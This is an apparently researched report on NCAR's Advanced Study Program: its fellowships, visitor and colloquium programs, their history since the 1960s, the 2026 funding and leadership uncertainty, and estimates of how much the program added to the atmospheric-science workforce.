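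NSF's budget is also in doubt. In May, a House committee proposed $7.0 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, a cut of $1.75 billion, or 20 percent, according to the University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available*. NSF's research account would lose about 10 percent. Villafranca (2026), writing for the American Geophysical Union in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, considered this a partial victory because the president had asked for deeper cuts. The Senate had yet to act.

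NCAR and UCAR have both changed leaders. Eric Barron became UCAR's interim president on May 4, three months earlier than planned, because of his predecessor's health. Barron had started at NCAR as a postdoctoral fellow in 1980, according to UCAR (2026). In November UCAR named Gretchen Mullendore interim director of NCAR to replace Everette Joseph, whose last day was November 13. UCAR had extended Joseph's term to 2029. A petition, *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026), claims that UCAR forced Joseph out, but its evidence is mostly inconsistencies between the letters announcing his departure.

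### What has happened to the fellowships

Fellowships have continued at close to their former size. Between the two calls, NCAR cut the number of new places from about eight to about seven and raised the stipend by 2.7 percent. It had ten places a year in 2014, so the decline began well before the White House announcement. In August 2026, UCAR (2026) also invited applications for the 2027 round of a related fellowship for university faculty.

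The effect on who accepts a fellowship is harder to see. People who applied by September 2025 did not know about NSF's plan to break up NCAR, and NCAR had promised them an answer by April 2026. Anyone with an offer had to decide whether to move to Boulder for two years while NSF was pursuing that plan. The share who accepted would be the best measure of the damage so far, but NCAR did not include it in the 2026 call.

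Figures for the rest of the staff give some indication. Jackson found that UCAR had lost eight people from the laboratory that runs the supercomputer and 16 from elsewhere, that it was struggling to recruit, and that resignations would probably continue. Those 24 are under 2 percent of UCAR's nearly 1,400 employees, but they had specialized knowledge, and a single departure could set back a fellow who needs the supercomputer or came to work with a particular mentor. Zhang's account of the order doesn't mention fellows. Fellows on two-year appointments may worry less than permanent staff about where NCAR will be in 2035, but they have more reason to worry about references and their next job.

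Young scientists did come up in the protests. *The Future Of NCAR Remains Highly Uncertain* (Henson, 2026) reports that David Stensrud, the outgoing president of the American Meteorological Society, told a public meeting in January that losing NCAR's work with the next generation would be a "tremendous loss".

A breakup would probably harm the program more than any one laboratory. NSF could transfer the supercomputer, the aircraft, and perhaps a research group largely intact. But the fellowships work because many laboratories share one employer and one town, and an organization that took over only one part would have no obvious reason to pay for a fellow whose subject belonged to another. If our chemist accepts an offer in April 2027, the project depends on NCAR staying together until the fall of 2029.

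## What did visitors and summer students come to NCAR for?

NCAR had visiting scientists three years before it appointed its first Advanced Study Program fellows. In the summer of 1961, soon after the center moved into its first rooms, several scientists from universities and other institutions came to work with the permanent staff, which Roberts was still recruiting. That autumn he told UCAR's trustees that the arrangement was highly effective and that NCAR's first publications would come from the visitors' work with the staff.

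This was a reasonable expectation for such a new center. A staff scientist hired that spring might need a year to produce anything, while a professor could arrive with a half-finished problem and spend the summer on it without having to teach. Hallgren doesn't report whether the papers appeared.

Some of the visitors came from universities outside UCAR. In 1959 the trustees had limited the corporation to 14 members on the understanding that other universities could readily use its programs and facilities, and the summer visits were an early chance to provide that access.

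### Neither benefit nor penalty

In April 1961 the trustees asked for a committee on joint appointments, in which a scientist would work for both NCAR and a university. Morris Neiburger, who had warned in 1958 that a large institute would strip the universities of meteorologists, chaired it. In October the committee advised the trustees to give Roberts as much discretion as possible until he had enough experience for them to write specific rules. It also advised them to judge appointments mainly by whether they advanced the atmospheric sciences as a whole, and thought that an appointment should neither benefit nor penalize the visitor.

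Professors who earned more in Boulder than at home would have a reason to stay, and NCAR would be competing for faculty with the departments it was supposed to help. Those who lost money by coming would stay away. If they neither gained nor lost money, they would presumably come for the research.

The trustees approved a policy on visiting scientists in October 1962. Hallgren does not give its terms, but she describes its effect on scientists at the High Altitude Observatory who also held posts at the University of Colorado. From July 1964 they had to choose between an appointment at the university and one at NCAR, and those who chose the university became visitors on the same terms as professors from anywhere else. The university, which was next door and had once been responsible for the observatory, lost a privilege that no other member of UCAR had.

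### Why a summer was too short

Hallgren implies that the visits of the early 1960s, mostly a summer or less, were too short, but she doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that ten weeks is enough to finish a piece of research but rarely enough to start one in an unfamiliar field. The physicists and chemists whom the planners of 1958 had hoped to attract would have spent most of the summer learning about the atmosphere, so short visits mostly suited people who were already meteorologists.

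Short visits also did little to staff the center. The 1959 plan expected visitors to make up about half of NCAR's scientists. A ten-week visitor fills about a fifth of a full-time post, so NCAR would have needed about five summer visitors for each post. They would all have come at the same time, and their offices would have been empty by October.

The one-year fellowships that NCAR proposed in the fall of 1963 were one remedy. Another was the six-month Rossby fellowship, for which UCAR had already set aside money from its Venture Fund. The American Meteorological Society was to choose the scholar. A senior professor could cover about six months with a semester's sabbatical and part of a summer, and so take the post without resigning. Hallgren records that the society approved the idea later that year, but she names no one who held the fellowship.

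NCAR also tried bringing people in for particular projects. In 1965 Roberts proposed a division for applied problems such as air pollution and changes to the climate, staffed largely by research groups on short-term appointments. UCAR's Evaluation and Goals Committee liked the purpose but didn't want a new division. In 1966 NCAR created a small program instead, with a chief and a few project managers who were to borrow everyone else from other parts of NCAR or from outside. One of its jobs was to test sites in Hawaii, Chile, Mexico and Arizona for a solar observatory. NCAR closed the program in 1969.

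### Sending NCAR's scientists to the universities

In January 1965 Roberts proposed also sending NCAR scientists to universities as affiliate professors. They would belong to a university's faculty over a long period while keeping their jobs at NCAR. He suggested that they spend a semester at the university every two years. The trustees' executive committee approved the idea and, in principle, a first appointment, for Patrick Squires at Colorado State University.

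In October a trustees' committee endorsed a slightly less ambitious version. An appointment would last three years, and the scientist would be expected to spend at least one full semester of that time at the university. NCAR would pay half the salary for that semester and the whole cost of shorter visits, up to six weeks a year, for duties such as supervising students.

A university therefore got an experienced researcher for a semester at half the usual cost or less, and some help in the years between. NCAR's scientists got access to graduate students, which the center lacked because it awards no degrees. Roberts also benefited politically, because department heads had complained about NCAR's recruiting and an affiliate professorship gave some of them back part of a scientist's time. But a semester is a long absence from an experiment or a field project, and Hallgren doesn't report how many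 staff were willing to go.

### Summer courses

In the summer of 1966 NCAR ran three courses for graduate students. Two taught students to use equipment. The aviation facility ran an eight-week course on what aircraft can and cannot do as research tools, and the computing facility ran a similar introduction to high-speed computers.

The aircraft course resulted from a survey of what research aircraft the country needed. In early 1964, the scientists NCAR had consulted from universities, government and industry recommended that the center train people in observing from the air as well as acquire planes. NCAR was paying for aircraft that universities could borrow, and it needed professors who knew how to plan a flight. Few departments could have taught this, since hardly any had a plane. Both courses were still running at the end of the decade.

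The third course was the Advanced Study Program's first summer colloquium, on thermal convection, the motion that starts when fluid heated from below rises. Convection drives thunderstorms and carries heat through the outer layers of the sun, so the subject suited a center that employed both meteorologists and solar physicists. According to UCAR's *The ASP Summer Colloquium* (2011), Philip Thompson directed the colloquium, and 18 lecturers and 15 students from 22 universities took part.

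The colloquium lasted six weeks. In the early years there was often only one lecture a day, which left the students plenty of time to revise their notes and talk to the lecturers. They also wrote short reports on their own research. A student from a small department might have had only one professor who knew anything about convection, while the colloquium had more lecturers than students.

NCAR's *Previous ASP Colloquia* lists 59 colloquia and related workshops from 1966 to 2023. The program held at least one every year except 1977, 1979, 1981 to 1983, 1985 and 2020. NCAR gives no reason for the gaps, although the pandemic probably explains the 2020 gap. In the 1960s, the program ran several colloquia jointly with the observatory and the University of Colorado, on subjects such as the solar corona. Later subjects included hurricanes, air quality policy, and climate and health.

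### The 2014 colloquium

From July 21 to August 6, 2014, the subject was uncertainty in climate change research. NCAR's *Uncertainty in climate change research* names four organizers: Linda Mearns of NCAR, the chair; Chris Forest of Pennsylvania State University; and Haley Fowler of Newcastle University and Rob Wilby of Loughborough University, both in Britain. They wanted graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and other young scientists to trace uncertainty from climate projections to the effects of climate change and the decisions people make about them.

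A student who wants to know how often a river will flood in 2080 needs an assumption about future emissions, a global model that turns emissions into warming, a method for estimating rainfall over one valley, and a model of the river. A local government then has to decide how high to build a wall. Every step adds uncertainty, and most researchers specialize in only one. Someone could spend a doctorate improving the river model when nearly all the uncertainty came from the rainfall.

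The organizers hoped to prevent this kind of mistake. Mearns told UCAR that research on any related topic is better when the researcher understands the wider climate problem. The colloquium was also meant to teach students rigorous methods for handling uncertainty, and to make clear what is certain about climate change. Students showed each other their research at a poster session over dinner. Senior researchers usually join a colloquium for several days in the middle, to teach the subject and discuss it among themselves.

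Lance Bosart of the University at Albany, who co-led the 2012 colloquium, thought universities would find such an event hard to organize, while NCAR had the resources and experience. The 2014 colloquium only partly supports this view. Three of its four organizers worked elsewhere, so NCAR probably contributed money, space and staff experienced in running colloquia, more than expertise that universities lacked. Mearns and Bosart were also describing events they had led themselves, and UCAR's article has no evidence of what students did differently afterwards.

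### Visits have become shorter

In 1963, NCAR decided that a summer was too short for most visitors. It has since shortened several kinds of stay, and those it now offers students and professors mostly last a summer or less.

| Stay | Earlier length | Current length |
|---|---|---|
| Summer colloquium | 6 weeks (1966) | 2 weeks (2026) |
| Graduate visit | 3 to 12 months (2014) | 2 to 3 months (2027) |
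| Faculty visit | sabbatical (2014) | 1 to 3 months (2027) |

The colloquium had shrunk to two weeks by 2011, partly because of tight budgets. Students told NCAR that they could not finish an independent research project in that time, so the program extended the colloquium to three weeks, with a week in the middle for about 50 people, half of them students, to discuss open questions in the field. UCAR wrote that the longer version was meant to be permanent, but the 2014 colloquium lasted two and a half weeks and the 2026 one lasted two. The 2026 colloquium was about compound hazards, which are dangers that occur together, and UCAR invited students who wanted to learn to study them with people from other disciplines. Unidata's *2026 EdEC ASP Summer Colloquium* says that NCAR paid the travel and living costs of 25 graduate students.

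Graduate visits are for students who want to do part of their thesis research at NCAR. On an older home page, NCAR said its staff could bring in students for three to 12 months if their thesis advisers agreed. For 2025, NSF NCAR (2024) offered visits of two to six months. For 2027, the limit is three months unless the student's university or host at NCAR pays for a longer stay, according to NSF NCAR's *Graduate Visitor Program*.

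NSF NCAR gives no reason for the cuts, but shorter visits let the same money pay for more of them. Students get one return trip to Boulder and $2,500 a month toward the cost of a second home, while their universities keep paying their salaries or stipends. A year's visit would cost NCAR $30,000 in allowances, enough for four three-month visits. Three months is long enough to learn to use one of NCAR's computer models with help from the people who wrote it, but probably too short to plan a field experiment, carry it out and analyze the results.

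With so little time, the student has to arrive knowing what to do. Students must find a host among NCAR's scientists or engineers before applying, and the two write a work plan together. NCAR's scientists may not help postdoctoral applicants with their proposals, but a graduate student already has a thesis topic and mostly needs someone with the right expertise. The host gets a few months' work from a student whose salary another institution pays. NCAR also pays for the student's adviser to come for a week, which is a cheap way to start a collaboration between two senior scientists.

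Foreign students at universities outside the United States can no longer apply because of longer visa waits and higher visa costs, according to NSF NCAR. American students at foreign universities still can, but their university or the host laboratory is expected to help with the extra travel.

### Professors in residence

In 2014 the Advanced Study Program paid for professors to spend sabbaticals at NCAR and for NCAR scientists to spend them at universities. ESWN's *NCAR Advanced Study Program, Faculty Fellowship* adds that the program emphasized early-career professors and universities that were UCAR members or affiliates.

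That program seems to have lapsed. In July 2025, *NSF NCAR EdEC Faculty Fellowship Program* (Ramos Valle, 2025) announced a new opportunity for professors at any American university to visit for one to three months, with money for each to bring a student. A year later the money for students was gone. NSF NCAR's *Faculty Fellowship Program*, which sets the terms for 2027, doesn't provide for sending NCAR's own scientists to universities, so that half of the exchange that Roberts started in 1965 is missing.

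The current terms are very close to what Neiburger's committee recommended in 1961. Professors get travel costs and an allowance of $7,500 a month, meant only to cover the expense of living in two places, and they must sign an affidavit that they still have a home elsewhere. A professor on paid leave should end up about even, as the committee wanted, but one who comes in the summer and whose university pays for only nine months' work a year could miss out on other summer earnings.

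In return, each professor must share a skill with NCAR's staff, for instance by running a technical workshop or a seminar on teaching. The professor gets a collaborator and can use NCAR's computers as far as the host laboratory can spare them. NCAR hopes for joint papers and grant proposals, and it chooses projects that fit its strategic priorities. No one can receive the fellowship twice, so the collaborators have to find other funding for further visits.

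### The Thompson Lectures

The shortest stays, about three days, are for eminent scientists. The Thompson Lecture Series, named after the Advanced Study Program's founder, has brought them to Boulder since 1998. NCAR's postdoctoral researchers choose the lecturers, who have included Paul Crutzen, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, and Susan Solomon and Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

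The lecturer's main job is to talk to young scientists. When the cloud physicist Ulrike Lohmann came in December 2014, she gave two talks, one for a general audience and one for specialists. Zarzycki (2014), in *Thompson Lecture Series w/ Dr. Ulrike Lohmann, Dec 9-12*, invited postdocs to sign up for 13 individual meetings with her over two days. They could also join her for two lunches, a breakfast discussion, a potluck dinner with their families and a tour of NCAR's research aircraft hangar. Zarzycki, a fellow himself, urged people to take part even if their research differed from Lohmann's, since she might have useful career advice.

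Roberts had used short visits differently at the High Altitude Observatory, which from 1956 invited a distinguished scientist each year to examine its research and report to its trustees. James Van Allen, who discovered the Earth's radiation belts, came in 1959. The trustees were so satisfied that they saw no further need for a scientist on their board. Thompson lecturers also hear about NCAR's research, but they advise the researchers themselves.

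### How many people came?

NCAR doesn't seem to have published a total of its visitors for any period. Hallgren gives no figures for the 1960s beyond "several" in 1961, and NSF NCAR's current descriptions of its graduate and faculty visits don't include the number of people accepted. Records for at least a few years probably still exist, since the NCAR Archives catalog lists a folder covering 1964 to 1966, under *Summer Visitors/ Students*, that someone could use to make a count.

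Attendance at the colloquia is a little easier to estimate. There were 15 students in 1966 and 25 in 2019, according to Colorado State University's *Colloquium offers grad students cutting-edge atmospheric science* (2019), and NCAR offered to pay for 25 again in 2026. If the other colloquia were of similar size, between about 900 and 1,500 students attended the 59 events up to 2023. The true number could be outside that range, since the list includes a few workshops that may not have been for students. Three of the 25 students in 2019 came from Colorado State, which is about an hour's drive from Boulder and has exchanged people with NCAR since Squires's appointment in 1965.

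## Did physicists and mathematicians move into atmospheric science through the program?

Some probably did, but nobody seems to have worked out how many. NCAR doesn't appear to have published a list of the fellows it appointed in the 1960s, and the easiest careers to trace are mostly those of people who joined the center in other ways.

The founders hoped to draw in people from allied sciences. A fellow who fulfilled that hope would have had a doctorate in another subject and kept working on the atmosphere after leaving NCAR. Even then, the program might not have caused the move, because a physicist who applied to an atmospheric research center must already have had some interest in the atmosphere.

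### The group of 1966–67

The best test would be to follow the careers of the ten people NCAR appointed for 1966–67. They were the first full-sized group, and their careers are long over. Following all ten would also include anyone who went back to physics, whom an anniversary article would leave out. Hallgren gives the number of appointees but not their names or fields.

Other programs have made this easy to check. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) runs a summer program in geophysical fluid dynamics, the study of how air, oceans and the Earth's interior flow. WHOI's web page *GFD Previous Program Fellows* lists fellows by year with their universities and report titles, so anyone could look up what the fellows of an earlier year did next. In 2026, one fellow from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the Earth's mantle, and another from Yale worked on moving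 heat with sound waves.

NCAR has the records to produce something similar. The most promising file in the NCAR Archives is *Advanced Study Program, 1970* (1970), which includes a review of the activities of the program's postdoctoral and long-term visiting appointees. By then the 1966–67 fellows would have been gone for about three years, long enough to have found their next jobs.

The closest published substitute is the center's weekly newsletter, NCAR's *Calendar Notes* (1966). In the middle of August 1966 it listed ten visitors who would arrive between late August and November:

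| Visitor | Coming from | Stay | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumen Bojkov (postdoc) | Meteorological Services of Canada | 1 year | London, Thompson |
| Theodore Cannon (postdoc) | Physics, Oregon State University | 2 years | Sartor |
| D. G. Parkyn (postdoc) | Applied mathematics, University of Cape Town | 1 year | Thompson |
| Arne Grammeltvedt | Geophysics, University of Oslo | 1 year | Thompson |
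| Bruce Morton | Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution | 6 months | Thompson |
| Peter Saunders | Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution | 1 year | Lilly |
| Ignaz Vergeiner | Meteorology and geophysics, University of Innsbruck | 1 year | Lilly |
| J. J. Taljaard | Weather Bureau, Pretoria | 1 year | Newton |
| Kvetoslav Spurny | Physical chemistry, Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences | 1 year | Lodge |
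| Günter Brückner | University observatory, Göttingen | 1 year | High Altitude Observatory |

The number of names, ten, is a coincidence. NCAR was announcing all its visitors, including guests of the laboratories and the observatory. It described only three as postdoctoral and didn't identify which ones belonged to the Advanced Study Program.

Thompson was by then running the program instead of the laboratory, so the four people he hosted were probably program appointees. Morton was an established scientist, but the title of the 1970 review suggests that the program appointed long-term visitors as well as postdocs.

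If this guess is right, at least two of the four would have stayed in the field anyway. Bojkov came from a weather service and Grammeltvedt from an institute of geophysics. Morton was a mathematician at the University of Manchester, but he was already working on problems of this kind. In November he spoke at NCAR on "Taylor Columns and Blocking Flows". A Taylor column forms when a rapidly spinning fluid flows past an obstacle and goes around it at every height, as though the obstacle reached the top of the fluid. Blocking happens when a stationary weather system diverts the usual westerly winds, sometimes for more than a week.

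That leaves Parkyn, who may have been the sort of recruit NCAR hoped for. But applied mathematicians often study fluids, so Parkyn may already have worked on related problems, and NCAR's notice gives only a department and a date. The archive would be needed to establish what Parkyn worked on in Boulder and whether Parkyn continued that work in Cape Town.

Cannon looks like a clearer case of a change of field. Cannon came from a physics department to work with Doyne Sartor, who studied how raindrops form. But Cannon stayed two years, and the program's appointments lasted one. Sartor also belonged to the laboratory, so Cannon may have taken a postdoctoral job there rather than joining the program.

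Seven of the ten visitors came from institutions outside the United States. This was good for the science, but a South African mathematician who went home after a year did not help relieve the U.S. shortage.

### What a newcomer could learn in a week

In another issue of *Calendar Notes*, NCAR announced the program's seminars for the first week of November 1966. They suggest how the program introduced people from other sciences to atmospheric science.

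On Tuesday Sydney Chapman, a British mathematician who had spent much of his career on the upper atmosphere, began a course on the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer that starts about 60 kilometers up. The sun heats the upper air every day and sets it moving through the Earth's magnetic field. Because this air conducts electricity, its motion generates currents that make compass readings on the ground vary slightly over the day. A new physics PhD would already have known the electromagnetism but would have been unfamiliar with the winds.

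Chapman's course ran for an hour and a half every Tuesday until December 13, or about ten hours in all. The program sponsored it jointly with the University of Colorado's astro-geophysics department. NCAR's scientists attended alongside graduate students who were taking it for credit, so a fellow could take a short university course without enrolling.

On Thursday Y. Hsueh of the University of Washington spoke about how changing winds and the shape of the sea floor affect the movement of ocean water. Hsueh was at NCAR for two weeks as Thompson's guest, so fellows had time to ask questions after the seminar.

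Fellows could also go to the laboratories' talks. That week these included Morton's lecture, one on the unsolved problem of why some crystals grow curved, and one on how air moves between the stratosphere and the layer below it. Someone who went to everything that week would have heard about rotating fluids, the ionosphere, crystals, ocean currents and the stratosphere. This was a good way to find a research problem, but ten hours on the ionosphere would not have taught a physicist how weather works.

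### Physicists and chemists on the staff

NCAR attracted people from other sciences before the program existed. By the end of 1962, its Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences had 14 research programs, which were strongest in atmospheric chemistry and in physical meteorology, which covers subjects such as clouds and radiation. Hallgren writes that this mix came from the scientists' own interests, and that NCAR did not consider it a serious imbalance.

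Edward Martell, for example, had studied at the University of Chicago under Willard Libby, the chemist who invented radiocarbon dating. In a 1988 interview on the history of NCAR, posted online by NOAA (2023), the interviewer introduced him as "a nuclear person" who worked on atmospheric chemistry and radioactive material. These skills were useful because scientists could trace the movement of air by the radioactive particles it carried from bomb tests. The November 1966 talk about the stratosphere relied partly on such measurements.

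Martell also brought in other chemists, including Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, who was his guest for most of August 1966. Keeling had been tracking the rise of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958.

Jack Calvert, who joined NCAR later, was an authority on photochemistry, the study of reactions that light sets off. A colleague told UCAR that Calvert was "really a lab chemist" but promoted field measurements. Calvert's group built instruments that others at NCAR took to Mauna Loa in Hawaii and Idaho Hill in Colorado. He also worked with NCAR scientist Sasha Madronich on one of the most detailed descriptions of the atmosphere's chemical reactions. He contributed more to atmospheric science than most fellows could in two years, but he did not need a fellowship because he was already an established chemist with many publications.

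The staff also included people who had trained in meteorology. Warren Washington joined NCAR as a research scientist in 1963, a year before he finished a doctorate in meteorology at Pennsylvania State University, according to a timeline from the NCAR Archives. In 1964 he and Akira Kasahara began building a general circulation model, a computer simulation of the whole atmosphere. Washington became one of NCAR's best-known scientists. In its obituary, UCAR (2024) recalled that he had turned down a better-paid job closer to his family because he wanted to be part of something new. The center's novelty could apparently attract people with or without a special program.

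### People who changed fields somewhere else

Several physicists and mathematicians became atmospheric scientists before they had much to do with NCAR. Cecil Leith, a physicist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, was already developing his own model of the global atmosphere when he chaired the panel that advised NCAR on its computing facility in 1964. The laboratory had computers that few meteorologists could use, and the atmosphere was a suitably hard problem for those machines.

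Francis Bretherton, an applied mathematician, entered atmospheric science in England, before he came to NCAR. He taught at Cambridge for most of the 1960s, won a prize from Britain's Royal Meteorological Society in 1970, and was already a leader in the field when he became NCAR's director in 1974.

Berrien Moore's path is closer to the one the program offered. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Virginia in 1969 and joined the University of New Hampshire faculty the same year. The University of Oklahoma's *Remembering Berrien Moore* lists the visiting posts he held while he was there, including ones at a laboratory of marine physics and chemistry in Paris and at the International Institute of Meteorology in Stockholm. He was also a fellow in a marine policy program at Woods Hole. By 1987 he was running New Hampshire's institute for the study of the Earth, oceans and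 space.

Moore's case suggests that temporary posts can help a mathematician change fields, which supports the founders' general idea. It also shows that NCAR was one of several places where someone could do this, so a fellow who moved into atmospheric science through the program might have done so without it.

### Fellows and possible fellows

William Blumen may be the best early example of what the founders wanted. According to a biographical note in Project 1947's *Appendix X*, which reproduces part of a University of Colorado study of UFOs from the late 1960s, he had a doctorate in physics from MIT. He did research at NCAR in dynamic meteorology, the physics of how air moves, and had become an assistant professor at the University of Colorado. If he was a fellow, the program taught a physicist about the atmosphere and supplied a university with a professor. But the note doesn't give his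 position at NCAR, and he could equally have been on the staff.

It is also unclear whether Joseph Klemp began as a fellow. He finished a doctorate in chemical engineering at Stanford in 1971 with a thesis on boundary layers, the thin layers of fluid that friction slows near a surface. He went on to a career at NCAR, where he helped develop simulations of supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that produce most of the strongest tornadoes. Storms were a new subject for a chemical engineer, but the mathematics of flowing air is much the same near a surface as in a storm. People who know fluid mechanics probably find it easier to move into atmospheric science than other outsiders do.

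Two other well-known NCAR scientists came from fields further from atmospheric science. Stephen Schneider, who became a leading climate scientist, had trained in engineering and plasma physics, and Michael Glantz, who studied how climate affects societies, was a political scientist. Both may well have started as fellows, but UCAR's anniversary article mentions neither, and we can't credit the program for their moves into the field unless their appointment records show that they were fellows.

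The confirmed fellows are mostly recent, and the accounts of them give little detail. The chemical engineer who simulated water droplets, one of the successes that Chris Davis described in 2014, had clearly brought a method from another field. Mary Hayden's work on health and climate was also far from traditional meteorology, but UCAR doesn't give the subject of her doctorate, so it is hard to tell whether the program changed her direction or let her continue in it. Russ Schumacher, who became a professor of atmospheric science, was probably already a meteorologist when the program helped him.

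There don't seem to be any published accounts of a fellow who tried atmospheric science and gave it up. Some must have given it up, considering how little time they had. A physicist who returned to physics would have had little reason to write about the year in Boulder, and UCAR would have had little reason to ask about it. So we can't tell from the known cases how often the move worked.

### Which fields the program asks for now

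The planners of 1958 wanted physicists, chemists and mathematicians. The program still invites them, but NSF NCAR's general description of the fellowship also names engineers, biologists, geologists, economists and geographers. The list has grown with the center's subject, which now includes the oceans, living things and the effects of weather and climate on people.

In a recent advertisement on a job site, *Postdoctoral Research Fellow*, NCAR instead asks for a strong foundation in atmospheric science, solar science, Earth system science, science education research or engineering, and doesn't mention physics, chemistry or mathematics. The fellowship is still open to people from those fields, but a physicist who saw only the advertisement might not apply.

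Physicists in the program today may also differ less from meteorologists than those of 1964 did. Many universities now have doctoral programs in atmospheric science, and someone can write a thesis on clouds in a physics department or on smog in a chemistry department. A fellow with a doctorate in chemistry may have spent five years studying only the atmosphere. NCAR doesn't publish its fellows' fields or thesis topics, so it is impossible to tell how many are new to atmospheric science.

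The application favors people who have already begun to move into atmospheric science. The early fellows could listen to the lectures before they chose a problem, but applicants now have to propose one in advance. A particle physicist new to the field would have to learn enough about the atmosphere to write a convincing proposal while finishing a thesis on something else.

Few economists and geographers learn much atmospheric science as students, as was true of physicists in the 1960s. But economists and geographers already have a role at NCAR. An economist can propose to study who pays for flood damage and leave the rainfall to a colleague, while a physicist in 1964 had to become a meteorologist to be useful.

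## How much of the field's workforce and networks did the program build?

About 600 people have probably held the program's postdoctoral fellowship, though NCAR doesn't seem to have published an exact count. UCAR put the number of alumni at "more than 500" for the program's anniversary in 2014, and NSF NCAR still uses that phrase in 2026, although about a dozen classes have started since 2014. The original figure may have been an estimate. The program made eight appointments in its first two years, and if it made ten a year from 1966 to 2014, the total would have been 498. Another 12 classes of seven to ten people would bring it to roughly 580 to 620.

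UCAR also wrote in 2014 that these alumni "now occupy prominent positions" in the atmospheric sciences. That can't have been true of all of them, since a fellow who arrived at 28 in 1964 would have been 78 by then. NSF NCAR now says this only of "many" former fellows.

### Fellows and new doctorates

Atmospheric science has grown so much since 1966 that ten fellows a year, a large number then, is a small one now. American universities awarded 34 doctorates in the subject in 1966 and 147 in 2006, according to the National Science Foundation's *Atmospheric sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*. For recent years, *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*, from NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, combines atmospheric science with oceanography and marine science, and it lists 621 doctorates in the combined category in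 2024. Atmospheric science made up 40 or 41 percent of that category in 1994, 1999 and 2004, so a reasonable guess for 2024 is about 250 atmospheric science doctorates.

| Year | New US doctorates in atmospheric science | New fellows | Fellows per 100 doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 34 | 10 | 29 |
| 1986 | 78 | about 10 | 13 |
| 2006 | 147 | about 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | about 250 | about 8 | 3 |

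The rows for 1986 and 2006 use an assumed intake of ten people a year, which was the actual intake in 1966 and 2014. The last column only compares the size of the program with the output of the universities. It is not the share of new atmospheric scientists who became fellows, because some fellows had doctorates from other countries or in other subjects.

Judging by these figures, the universities themselves did most to end the shortage of the 1950s. In 1958, when the country was producing about ten new doctorates a year, the university committee wanted at least 50 to 60. Universities awarded 55 in 1970. The committee and NSF may have defined the field differently, but hardly by enough to explain a fivefold rise.

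The program can't have caused much of that growth. Most of the people who received doctorates in 1966 must have started graduate school before NCAR appointed its first fellows, and by the middle of 1970 the program had made only about 50 appointments. A fellowship could enlarge the field by bringing in people from other subjects or countries, or by keeping people who would otherwise have left, but it didn't produce a doctorate.

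The program's summer colloquium reaches more people than the fellowship. If 25 students attend each year and universities award about 250 doctorates in the field, up to one in ten new atmospheric scientists may have attended one during graduate school. The true share is lower if many students come from abroad or from other fields. But a colloquium now lasts two weeks, compared with two years for a fellowship.

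### Where the fellows went

About half of the program's alumni work in academia, according to *Improving Postdoctoral Training Programs through Alumni Perspectives and Experiences* (Haacker, Vara and colleagues, 2024, *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*). This is the main published study of what happened to fellows, and it covers their careers, job satisfaction, experiences of mentoring and attitudes to diversity at work.

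The share of alumni who do research is probably well above the 50 percent who work in academia. UCAR's anniversary article also mentions alumni in government, nongovernmental and private organizations and at NCAR itself. Someone who runs a climate model at a federal laboratory, for example, is a full-time scientist outside academia. The share would be lower if the people who left science were also the ones who didn't respond, since they are usually the hardest to find and have the least reason to answer questions about their old field.

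Chris Davis, one of the seven authors, directed the program in 2014. People who run a program know its alumni best, but they also have an interest in making it look good. Haacker and colleagues reported some unwelcome results, which makes it less likely that they were just promoting the fellowship.

They found, for instance, that women felt less supported by their employers than men did, in their own careers and in service work such as mentoring. Most alumni no longer work at NCAR, so this is mainly evidence about universities and other employers. Some of the difference could come from age. Women earned 1 of 34 doctorates in atmospheric science in 1966 and 46 of 147 in 2006, so the women among the alumni are probably younger on average than the men, and people early in their careers may feel less secure. Comparing women and men who finished in the same decade would show whether age explains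 some of the difference.

Women also took part in a wider range of activities to support diversity, and they more often mentored people for altruistic reasons than because their job required it. This may be partly why they felt unsupported. An employer that doesn't expect someone to mentor is unlikely to give them time for it or count it toward promotion.

Haacker and colleagues also found that alumni change jobs more often than they used to and increasingly choose careers outside academia. They concluded that future postdocs will need training in leadership, grant writing, project management, and diversity and inclusion, as well as research and teaching. Fellows need training in grant writing partly because the program's main attraction is that their salaries don't depend on grants, so they can reach a first faculty job without ever having won one.

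### Who would have stayed anyway?

To say what the program achieved, we need to know what its fellows would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Many would probably have done well anyway, because the program chose them for scientific ability and leadership potential, and in 2014 it took about one applicant in twelve. The selection effect is the part of their later success that comes from choosing such people, and the counterfactual effect is the part that would not have happened without the fellowship.

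Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 people have held a fellowship and 250 of them stayed in research. If 35 percent of similar people without a fellowship stay in research, then 175 of the fellows would have stayed anyway, and the program added 75 researchers. If 48 percent of similar people stay, then 240 would have stayed anyway, and the program added ten. A survey of alumni would show that 50 percent stayed in either case.

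Today the alternative to a fellowship at NCAR is often a similar job elsewhere. Among people who finished doctorates in ocean, marine and atmospheric sciences in 2024 and reported their plans, 51 percent already had a definite postdoctoral position and another 25 percent had definite employment, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Geosciences, atmospheric, and ocean sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. An applicant who nearly won a fellowship would presumably do better than the average graduate, so 48 percent seems a more realistic comparison for recent fellows than 35 percent.

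The answer may have been different in the 1960s, at least for physicists. A physicist who didn't get one of NCAR's ten places would probably have taken a job in physics, which had many more posts. So the program could have had a large effect on the size of the field per fellow, even though it had few fellows.

If NCAR has kept its ranked lists of applicants, it could test this by comparing the careers of those just above and just below the cutoff in each year, who should be very similar apart from the fellowship. The study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 35 percent in the share who stay, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a difference between 50 and 48 percent would take nearly 10,000 in each group, many more than the program has ever appointed. NCAR could therefore find out whether the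 fellowship has a large effect on who stays, but not whether it has a small one.

Such a comparison would also understate the benefit, since some people below the cutoff would have taken other postdoctoral jobs at NCAR anyway. And the fellowship may change what people work on or how good their work is without changing whether they stay in research.

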